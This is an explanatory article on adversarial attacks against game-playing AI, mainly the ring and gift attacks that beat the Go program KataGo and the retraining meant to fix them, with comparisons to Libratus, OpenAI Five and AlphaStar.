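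Wu gives a more specific explanation in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant part of a group therefore has to travel one point at a time through many layers. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of 4 to the west.

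This works for a line of stones or a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel around and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has five liberties. After one lap, the total arriving from each direction already includes all five, so a stone that adds the two gets at least ten. Another lap would add five more in each direction. A ring close to capture could therefore appear to have plenty of liberties.

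To avoid this, the network would have to learn the harder task of tracking which liberties it had already counted. Training rarely rewarded this, because large rings that are not already safe are rare. Wu estimates that they arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to span them.

The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from positions he edited slightly. He used KataGo's ownership predictions to see which groups it rated as safe. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed the ring, and disappeared when he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. These tests show that the closed ring matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice.

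The article's writer doubted that double counting fully explained KataGo's failure, because the program correctly solves simpler problems involving groups with internal liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, since the program failed only when a large ring was present.

KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, because a separate algorithm supplies liberty counts as an input, as Wang and colleagues mention. But in Wu's 2019 design, these inputs mark only chains with one, two or three liberties. The network still has to judge larger numbers, and groups made up of several chains, on its own.

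Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the misjudgement was the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples. When RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had learned without taking it apart, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" He had noticed the misjudgement in several programs in about 2020 or 2021, well before the attack, but nobody knew then that an opponent could bring about such positions consistently.

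### Evidence from inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement in the network's internal calculations. They made pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, so that only one contained a complete ring. The change barely affected the score or the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Each layer of the network contains 256 channels, which are grids of numbers covering the whole board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the entire board when the researchers broke the ring. A similar edit to a position whose ring was already broken did not have this effect. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained on cyclic positions.

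These channels are therefore probably involved in the error, but the team cautioned that the error may not start there. Differences between the original and retrained networks had begun to grow several layers earlier. The comparison also doesn't show what the channels calculate, so they could represent a liberty count, a judgement that the group is safe, or something else.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which information can pass directly between distant points. The program reached professional strength, but cyclic attacks beat it too. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

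This result shows that the weakness does not depend on convolutions. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays only an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore and may settle on a rule for judging groups that fails on rings. Part of Wu's explanation could still be right, since a transformer might also learn a simple counting method that fails on rings, particularly if rings are very rare in its training games.

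The best-supported explanation for the weakness is that KataGo's training included too few cyclic positions. After Wu added a small share of them, the network's predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months. But this doesn't show what the network had been calculating before, and later attackers still found rings of stones that it evaluated incorrectly.

Newer methods might answer that question. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program related to Leela Zero. The researchers replaced parts of its network with layers designed to separate its calculations into features people could interpret. They traced how these features led the network to choose a move, and checked their account by changing features directly and observing the effect.

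There seems to be no comparable study of how KataGo misjudges rings. An earlier group that examined how Leela Zero counts liberties made little progress, according to a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A direct test of Wu's explanation would be to look for features that track the number of liberties and check whether their values rise too high when a ring closes. If lowering those values made KataGo defend the ring, double counting would be a much more convincing explanation.

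## Retraining KataGo against known attacks

If KataGo misjudges rings of stones because they almost never occurred in its training games, an obvious remedy is to add some. David Wu began to do this in December 2022. A repair of this kind can have three quite different results:

- KataGo stops losing to the attacker whose games the developers used for the repair.
- KataGo learns to judge rings in general, including shapes that were missing from its training.
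- New attacks of any kind become so expensive to train that few people could afford one.

Playing the old attacker again is enough to check whether the old attack still works. Testing whether KataGo can handle ring-shaped groups in general, or whether attacks now take a lot of compute to find, requires training a new attacker against the repaired network. Tseng and colleagues did this for three kinds of defence.

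### Attack positions in the training run

Wu started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the original attacker was already carrying out its attack. KataGo then played both sides to the end, so the result showed whether the ring survived. He also spent several hours adding variations by hand, in which the same group had more or fewer liberties or a different kind of eye. Without these, the network might have reduced its error by rating every ring as dead, even those that could survive.

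At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from attack positions. The training run produced about 266 million rows of data between the last network before the change and a network released in May 2023. At the run's average of roughly 51 rows per game, that is about 5.3 million games, and about 4,200 of them would have started from attack positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent because Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged.

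This retraining was enough to stop the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker, whereas the June 2022 network had lost every game. With search, the retrained network won all 400 test games.

The added positions did not noticeably weaken KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network had a rating of 3,951 with only 64 visits per move, above the highest rating any human had reached (3,877). But nobody trained a second copy without the attack positions, so KataGo's general improvement could have hidden a small loss of strength from the added positions.

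### New ring attacks on the retrained networks

Wang and colleagues then resumed training their attacker, this time against the retrained networks. It learned to build the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of near a corner, and began to win again. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with two later networks. The table shows how each version of KataGo did against the ring attacker trained to beat it:

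| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (before the repair) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

The compute figures include the compute used to train the earlier attackers from which each new one started. The 17.5% win rate comes from only 7 wins in 40 games, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. Even 7% would be remarkable for such a weak player against a network using 100,000 visits per move.

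The researchers trained the attackers for different lengths of time, so the rising win rates do not show that the repairs made KataGo worse. Wang and colleagues stopped training their attacker at a conference deadline, while it was still improving.

The attacker of December 2023 almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the positions already added to KataGo's training data had left fewer weaknesses to exploit, pushing the attacker towards a narrower method. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker's games too. By May, the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

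Starting from the May 2023 attacker, the team then trained another that builds a larger, oblong ring. The training took the equivalent of 293 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.7% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then. The new attacker also beat the December 2023 network, and at 65,536 visits it won more often than the attacker trained against that network (35% of games, compared with 27%). KataGo therefore already misjudged these larger rings before the February repair, which did not correct the flaw.

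Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the original attack, studied the new attackers' games and used both methods against the December 2023 network. The narrower one was hard to copy, and he failed more than 20 times before he beat KataGo at 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, he won by threatening to cut off a valuable part of the ring while reducing the liberties of the rest. KataGo gave up the smaller part and then missed its last chance to save the ring. With the other method, which used a larger ring, he beat KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

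### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a way to beat the December 2023 network without a ring. They started from a very early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to build rings, hoping it would learn a different attack. The new attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. They called this the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

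The attack depends on the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. Under positional superko, one version of this rule, the ban applies regardless of whose turn it is. Suppose the attacker has a dead group with only one eye. Three points in a row lie at the group's edge, with a KataGo stone on the middle point and the other two empty. The inner empty point is inside the attacker's group, and the outer one touches the KataGo stones surrounding the group.

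1. KataGo plays on the inner point. Its two stones there now have only one liberty, the outer point.
2. The attacker plays on the outer point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play in the middle again, which would capture the stone the attacker has just placed. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so the rule forbids this.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker fills the middle point. The inner point is now a second eye, so the group is alive.

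A human would leave the position alone or play on the outer point, which connects the KataGo stone to its neighbours and keeps the attacker's group dead.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the attacker two stones at the top of the board at move 206, when this did no harm. The attacker completed an eye there at move 263, so a second offer would save the attacker's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

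KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule currently forbids. But when Wu switched to a different version of the rule in these positions, the network's outputs did not change. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the exact version of the rule almost never matters and similar shapes are usually harmless.

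Pelrine also copied the gift attack, but only against KataGo with a single visit per move. He prepared three groups that a gift could save. He kept his other stones solid to limit KataGo's threats, because if KataGo makes a threat elsewhere and the attacker answers it, the board has changed and KataGo may recapture. KataGo saved one of Pelrine's groups at move 193 and the largest at move 215, and resigned soon afterwards.

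His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack makes conflicting demands on the search, because the gift must look worthwhile compared with moves elsewhere, but KataGo must not search it deeply enough to see the result two or three moves later. The search is more likely to miss a ring because the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

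After Wu added positions from the gift attacker's games to KataGo's training data, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The researchers did not train a second gift attacker, so it is unclear whether KataGo had learned how the rule affects such positions or had only learned to avoid the shapes in the examples.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after someone found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this with repeated rounds of training. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network as the defender and the original ring attacker as its opponent. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender.

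The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker, more than 200 times the share Wu had started with. The rest were self-play games, to preserve its ordinary strength. The final defender was still somewhat weaker than the network it started from, and lost 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker, although it rarely reached 100%. It also continued to beat the attackers from earlier rounds, so training did not cycle through the same strategies, as self-play can. The researchers think this was because the data window was large enough to hold games from every round.

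Every attacker still won by capturing a ring, but the rings differed in size, place on the board and the shape of the group inside. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop the others, but the network had to learn a defence to each new variant.

After nine rounds, the final attacker won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier attackers took 26% as much computation as training the defender. The final attacker also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two networks had been retrained by different methods but still shared some weaknesses.

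The final attacker had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because it had practised against every earlier version of the defender. The researchers therefore trained two more attackers with access only to the final version:

| Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Share of the defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves many of its own stones open to capture | 81% | 4% | 5% |
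| Begins the game by passing | 91% | 5% | 9% |

Both attackers build rings. In one game, shown in *Iterated adversarial training* and on the project website, the attacker passes on every turn until it places its first stone at move 9. The reason for the passing is unclear. It may produce a position unlike those in the network's training data, or it may suit the attacker's style in the rest of the game.

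These attackers did badly against deeper search, and their training had stopped making progress, which suggests that the nine rounds had made a strong attack harder to find. But the original attacker had also improved very little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits, so a longer run might have succeeded here too. A strong attack did exist, since the final attacker won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

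### Transformers instead of convolutions

The third defence was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers that divides the board into squares of 2×2 points. It learned from self-play games, without any attack positions, and training took 563 GPU-days.

The team arranged three games to check that the transformer was strong enough for a fair test. *Vision transformer* reports that the model beat the professional Yilun Yang and split two games with another professional, Ryan Li. It lost the first game against Li after misplaying the flying knife, a corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo later used against KataGo. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the sequence, until Wu added positions from it. Li agreed to avoid the flying knife in the rematch, which the transformer won.

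The original ring attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer searched with 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out.

Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a transformer much deeper than 16 layers would do better, but distance across the board does not seem to be the main difficulty, because the program also misjudged a ring on a small board. The researchers built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning, but the program, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly.

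As the program grew stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the attackers. The same happened with a small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison, so more self-play did not correct the misjudgement in either type of network.

ResTNet, another research team's design, alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On the 19×19 board, it won 60.9% of its games against a set of four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional version. Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable on a set of ring positions from Wang and colleagues' work, but more robust than a convolutional network of similar size. The results on this fixed set of positions are encouraging, but they do not show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

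### What the repairs achieved

| Defence | Original ring attack | Rings in general | Cost of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions added to KataGo's training | Blocked | Not understood | Similar share of KataGo's compute |
| Nine rounds of training | Blocked in nearly every game | Not understood | Probably higher against deep search |
| Vision transformer | Rarely works without further training | Not understood | Not comparable, because the program's own training was so cheap |
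| ResTNet | Less effective on test positions | Not understood | Unknown |

Tseng and colleagues judge that a program doesn't understand a kind of position if an ordinary human player could take over at some point, without knowing what happens next, and consistently get a much better result. All the defended programs they tested fail this test. In the typical ring attacks, an amateur could capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring.

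Wu has suggested why examples of some rings teach the network so little about others. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he points to a rule of thumb for recognising a false eye, which is an eye that the opponent can eventually force a player to fill. An eye away from the edge of the board is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule can fail in a ring, where the stones on either side of the eye may be connected the long way round, making the eye real. Humans also find this confusing at first, but they can usually grasp it from a few examples.

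A network that learns each case more or less separately needs many more examples. Rings differ in size, eyes, liberties and the state of the groups inside and outside them. Even six such properties with three possibilities each would give 729 combinations, and the roughly 4,200 games in the first months of KataGo's retraining would average fewer than six per combination.

It is harder to establish whether attacks now take a lot of compute. A successful attack sets only an upper limit on the compute needed, because an undiscovered attack might need less. For any program, another upper limit is the compute needed to train an equally strong copy, which should win about half of its games against the original. An attack is therefore interesting only if it takes much less compute than training the copy.

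By that standard, KataGo's repairs have achieved little. The ring attackers' total computation rose from 2,223 GPU-days before the repair to 3,671 for the attacker of May 2024, but KataGo's training computation had nearly doubled, so the ratio between the two was about the same. Someone who can start from an existing attacker also needs only the additional training, which took 293 GPU-days in the most recent case.

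Retraining made attacks less reliable against deep search. The original attacker won 72% of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits. No later ring attacker won as often against a retrained KataGo network, even when the network used only 65,536 visits. This may be a real obstacle for an opponent without much computing power, or for a human who has to carry out the plan by hand.

There is also some reason to think that a much larger version of the nine-round experiment could work. The defender's training took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attackers' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Since defending against known attacks takes relatively little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks. It would be hard to know when to stop, because a defender that beats every attacker in the collection may still lose to a new one.

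They also suggest letting the defender update itself while an opponent learns to exploit it. All the networks in their experiments had fixed weights while the final attackers trained against them, so an attacker could practise against the same mistake for as long as it needed.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He expects that a large enough ring and an unusual combination of other features will still cause errors in some positions. This is consistent with Nate Morse's view of current KataGo.

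Retraining also protects only the networks that receive it. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a download page for specially trained versions, warns that one strong network from late 2024 may lack some later corrections of blind spots, because training to fix them continued through 2025. It also warns that very small networks may be unusually weak with large groups. A player who beats a KataGo bot with a ring may therefore have played an old or specialised version, so reports of such wins are hard to interpret unless they name the network.

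KataGo's developers have since begun switching it to transformer networks. On 29 July 2026, they released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, which they described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and self-play began to switch to them. By late 2026, a transformer was the highest-rated network in the run. The developers wrote in September that the new networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems.

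The release announcements do not mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that transformers alone solve the problem, but their program was much weaker than KataGo's transformers and had never trained on attack positions. KataGo's transformers may do better because their training run has included such positions since 2022.

No one seems to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The most useful test would start from the attacker that builds large rings and measure how much more training it needs to beat the current transformer. If it needed about 300 GPU-days again, the new networks would be no better protected than the old ones. If attackers trained from more than one starting point made no progress after several thousand GPU-days, that would be the first good evidence that attacking KataGo now takes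 a lot of compute.

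## How Libratus, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar changed after human play

KataGo's repairs began when people noticed its losses and chose positions for it to train on. The poker program Libratus, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar also changed between encounters with strong human players. Only Libratus automatically used its opponents' play to choose what to work on next while a match was still under way.

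| System | What changed | Data used | Who or what chose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, January 2017 | Replies to certain bet sizes | Bet sizes the players had used that day | Part of the program, every night |
| Dota 2 one-against-one bot, August 2017 | Network weights | Self-play, with one set of items copied from a human winner | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Network weights | Much more self-play | OpenAI's staff |
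| AlphaStar, 2019 | New networks | Recorded human games, then games between agents | DeepMind's staff chose the method, and other agents found the weaknesses |

### Libratus's precomputed strategy

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. Each player holds two private cards and combines them with shared cards that appear in three stages. Players bet in four rounds, one before any shared cards appear and one after each stage. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to everything they have.

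Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in advance. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus first solved a smaller version of the game, producing a strategy they call the blueprint. The smaller version included only some bet sizes, so a bet of $101 might count as $100. It also grouped similar hands in the last two rounds, which reduced 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round to 1.25 million groups.

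Libratus computed the blueprint by playing against itself, without using records of human play. It kept a running total, called regret, for each possible action. Suppose in some situation folding would earn 0, calling 20 and raising −10, and the program chooses each a third of the time. It earns 3.3 on average, so calling would earn 16.7 more than average, and the program adds 16.7 to the total for calling. It then chooses actions with higher totals more often. Over many games, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the smaller game.

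### Solving the rest of a hand during play

Libratus mostly followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. Doing this earlier would have taken too much computation, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), because each calculation had to extend to the end of the game.

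Hidden cards make such calculations risky. The right way to play the rest of a hand depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent has played so far. Some earlier programs assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently.

Libratus avoided this by letting the imagined opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking what the hand would have been worth under the blueprint. The new strategy therefore had to leave the opponent little or nothing to gain, whatever cards they held.

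Brown and Sandholm tested this in simplified games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. In one game, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 41.3. Recalculating as if the opponent followed the blueprint raised it to 397, while the safer method lowered it to 9.8.

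When an opponent made a bet of an unexpected size, Libratus could also add that size to its calculation instead of rounding it to a familiar one. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes this technique and reports that it reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 in another small game. The calculations affect only the current hand, just as a new search in Go affects only the current game.

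### The overnight module

In the first two rounds, Libratus still usually rounded unfamiliar bets to a nearby size, so its opponents could look for bets that it rounded badly. Suppose the pot contains $200 and a player bets $100. Calling costs $100 for a chance at a final pot of $400, so it breaks even with a hand that wins 25% of the time, ignoring later betting. If the bet is $150, the hand must win 30% of the time to break even. A program that treats $150 as $100 will call with a hand that wins 27% of the time and lose an average of $15. Libratus's blueprint included many bet sizes in these rounds, so its rounding errors were normally much smaller than this.

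The overnight module reduced these errors as the match went on:

1. During the day, it recorded the bet sizes that the four human players used in the first betting round.
2. It chose three of them, giving priority to sizes that the players used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, it calculated an equilibrium strategy for play after each of these bets.
4. In the morning, it added the calculations that had come close enough to a stable answer.

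Brown and Sandholm limited Libratus's self-improvement module to adding three bet sizes a day because the computers could typically fix that many gaps in 24 hours. The module could therefore have added at most about 57 bet sizes over the 20-day match.

Libratus used the players' bets to find gaps in its strategy, but not to decide how to fill them. Suppose the players often made an unusual raise with weak hands. The module would calculate how to answer that raise from an opponent who made it with a sensible mixture of hands, rather than how to punish these players for making it too often. Brown and Sandholm avoided such exploitation because it could have let opponents exploit Libratus in return. They also point out that the repairs work against any opponent, not only the ones who exposed the gaps.

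There was one partial exception. The module usually computed answers for an opponent who could choose between the new bet size and a standard one. Sometimes it left out the standard size, which amounts to assuming the opponent always makes the unusual bet. Brown and Sandholm call this version riskier and "even exploitative". Libratus used these answers only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

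Under the same-position test, most of the repairs do not count as adaptation to particular players. The exception is that Libratus's reply could depend on how often its opponent had used a certain bet. If Libratus checked this separately for each player, it was adapting to that player in a very limited way.

### How much the overnight repairs helped

Libratus played 120,000 hands in January 2017 against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in this form of poker. The players shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,640 big blinds in total, and beat each player individually. A result this good would be very unlikely by luck alone (p = 0.0002).

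The overnight module's share of this margin is harder to determine. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier poker program, the plain blueprint lost by 0.008 big blinds per hand, which was within the margin of error. With calculations during play, Libratus won by 0.063 big blinds per hand, so these calculations accounted for much of its strength even without overnight repairs.

Unlike the human players, Baby Tartanian8 didn't search for gaps in Libratus's strategy, so these tests can't show how valuable the repairs were. A more direct test would have professionals play Libratus with and without the overnight additions, to see whether they could keep winning money with the same unusual bets against the version without them.

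### The Dota 2 bot of 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a character called a hero. Towers defend each base, and groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy. OpenAI first built a bot for a version of the game with one player on each side. According to OpenAI, both this bot and its later five-player system started with random weights and learned entirely from self-play, without search or recordings of human games.

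OpenAI tested the smaller bot against professionals in August 2017, during the week of The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how it changed:

- **Monday:** The professional Pajkatt won one of three games by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. He baited the bot into fighting, then used the wand and other items to heal.
- **Wednesday:** An updated bot beat Arteezy, one of the top players, 10–0.
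- **Thursday:** After more training, the bot beat Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail then won two of three games against Wednesday's version.

The bot had never faced an opponent with an early wand because it did not choose items freely during training. OpenAI's staff had approved a few dozen sets of items, and Pajkatt's set was not among them. After a person identified the missing item from his game, the staff added the set. The bot then learned to deal with the wand through self-play, not directly from the human game.

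OpenAI does not give the bot's results against the wand before and after this change. The bot's better results later in the week could also have come from general training. Sumail's games suggest that one more day of training made a difference, although nine games are too few to be sure.

The staff also changed the bot more directly, by combining two versions of it. On Wednesday afternoon, they noticed that the latest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game, which it had learned to do as bait for copies of itself. Further self-play taught the bot to counter the trick, but in the meantime the staff had Monday's version play the opening and the new version play the rest. They finished 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived.

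### Three ways to beat the bot

OpenAI then let people at The International play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. They found three methods:

- **Creep pulling:** The player repeatedly attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared and led them around the map. Dozens of creeps ended up chasing the player, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
- **Early speed:** The player bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which gave a large advantage in movement speed. This made it possible to kill the bot early, and the player then needed only one more kill to win.
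- **Early attacks:** The player killed the bot near the start by landing three to five attacks called razes in quick succession.

Creep pulling is the clearest weakness of the three because the player doesn't have to outfight the bot, and it uses a situation that two copies of the bot would rarely create. The early attacks required a lot of skill, and OpenAI mentions only strong players winning with them, so those wins may show that an excellent player could sometimes beat the bot in an ordinary fight.

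OpenAI wrote that it could fix these problems much as it had fixed the problem with the wand, but did not report doing so. Its staff had already turned to the five-player game, where they expected to need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" without a separate fix for each. The 2017 retraining is therefore evidence about the wand, and perhaps the baiting trick, but not about these three methods.

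### OpenAI Five's training

OpenAI Five, the five-player system, trained from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Games against older versions rewarded it for still being able to beat strategies it had stopped using. The developers also varied the heroes and items in training games to prepare the system for different human strategies.

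In August 2018, OpenAI Five won the first two games of a match against a strong team that included four current or former professionals. The audience then deliberately picked bad heroes for it in the third game, and the humans won (OpenAI, 2018). It also lost to professional teams at The International that month. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* lists more training, bug fixes and the removal of hand-written rules as the next steps.

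In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the system's improvement since The International mainly to eight times as much training computation. By the OG match, it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from 10,000 before The International. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one, though the old one had trained under earlier game rules.

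Besides training OpenAI Five for longer, its developers made over 20 major changes to the network or the game. They transferred the existing weights each time because starting again would have taken too long. They also switched to a new version of Dota eight days before the OG match. There is no sign that they trained the system to counter particular human opponents. It improved through self-play, so the developers mainly learned from the 2018 losses that it needed to get stronger.

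### The public games of April 2019

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019 to look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%.

This figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them after a bad selection of heroes, before the main game began. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. That is still remarkable, but players completed far fewer attempts to find a weakness than the headline number suggests.

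Berner and colleagues report that 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least once. One team had 10 of the 42 human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget also mentions three other teams that won three games in a row, but this doesn't fit these totals. Those four teams would have 19 wins, and the remaining 25 teams would bring the total to at least 44. The sources may have counted teams differently.

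The team that won ten games almost certainly had unusually good players, had found an effective plan, or both. The event lasted 78 hours, enough time for roughly 100 consecutive 45-minute games. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would have about a one in ten million chance of winning ten or more by luck.

Neither Berner and colleagues nor the press reports describe how this team played, so it is unclear whether it used the same plan each time. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that only 115 people beat the system and that their average rating was 6,500, well above that of most players. If each of the 29 winning teams had five human members, the teams had 145 places in total, so some people must have won with more than one team and could have carried a plan from one to another.

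Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that players had worked together to list the system's weaknesses but had found no easy exploits. The results support him. If one team had found a trick as simple as creep pulling, others could probably have copied it within four days, and many more teams would have won repeatedly.

This is much weaker evidence about tricks that are hard to find. Researchers later trained an attacker against KataGo, but nobody did this against OpenAI Five. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. Rerun was a stronger general player, so its wins don't reveal a particular weakness. But they show that OpenAI Five was highly exploitable in the strict sense that some opponent could beat it almost every time, even though very few humans could beat it.

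OpenAI did not repair OpenAI Five after the public games either. People played a total of 10.7 years of games against or alongside it, about as much as self-play produced in an hour. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the system from competition, so no later version faced the team that had won ten games.

### MaNa's win against AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and control armies in real time. They can see enemy units only near their own, so they have to send scouts. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg).

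In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. Both matches were Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program was a collection of agents, chosen in proportions that approximated an equilibrium among them. AlphaStar used a different agent for each game, so a player who found a weakness in one could not count on the next having it.

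MaNa played again, live, on 24 January 2019, against a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as humans do. The earlier agents could see everything visible to their units at once. DeepMind had trained the prototype for only seven days.

AlphaStar gained an early advantage and sent a large army towards MaNa's base. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, and the whole army turned back to deal with them, according to The Escapist. A few units could have defended the base while the rest attacked. When the army returned, MaNa withdrew his units by air. He then repeated the manoeuvre, and AlphaStar kept sending its army back. A member of the forum discussion *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that it responded "perfectly consistently" and identified that consistency as the problem.

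The manoeuvre may not have decided the game by itself. The news post that opens the discussion credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, slow armoured units that are effective against AlphaStar's Stalkers. Another member reported that MaNa said the manoeuvre had not won him the match. Most likely, it delayed AlphaStar's attack while he built the army that defeated it.

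Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa: the prototype's limited camera view, its short training, and flaws that the earlier agents had shared but MaNa had not yet found. He favours the first two. The prototype seemed less willing to split its army and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, possibly because it could no longer watch both sides at once.

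One game is not enough to tell whether MaNa could have won the same way again. But AlphaStar responded with the same mistake each time during the game, which is good evidence that it did not adjust to what he was doing, even though its recurrent network could retain information about earlier events.

### The AlphaStar league

The new version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in October 2019 used a camera view, played all three races and had stricter limits on how fast it could act. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) states that this version's training started from networks that had imitated human games, not from the agents of earlier experiments. There is no evidence that the developers trained it on MaNa's win.

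The human games were 971,000 recordings of players in roughly the top fifth. They gave AlphaStar a wide range of strategies that self-play might never have found. For example, an agent that is good with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, so it may abandon them before learning to use them well. During later training, the developers penalised AlphaStar for acting too differently from the human-trained network and sometimes rewarded it for following a human plan.

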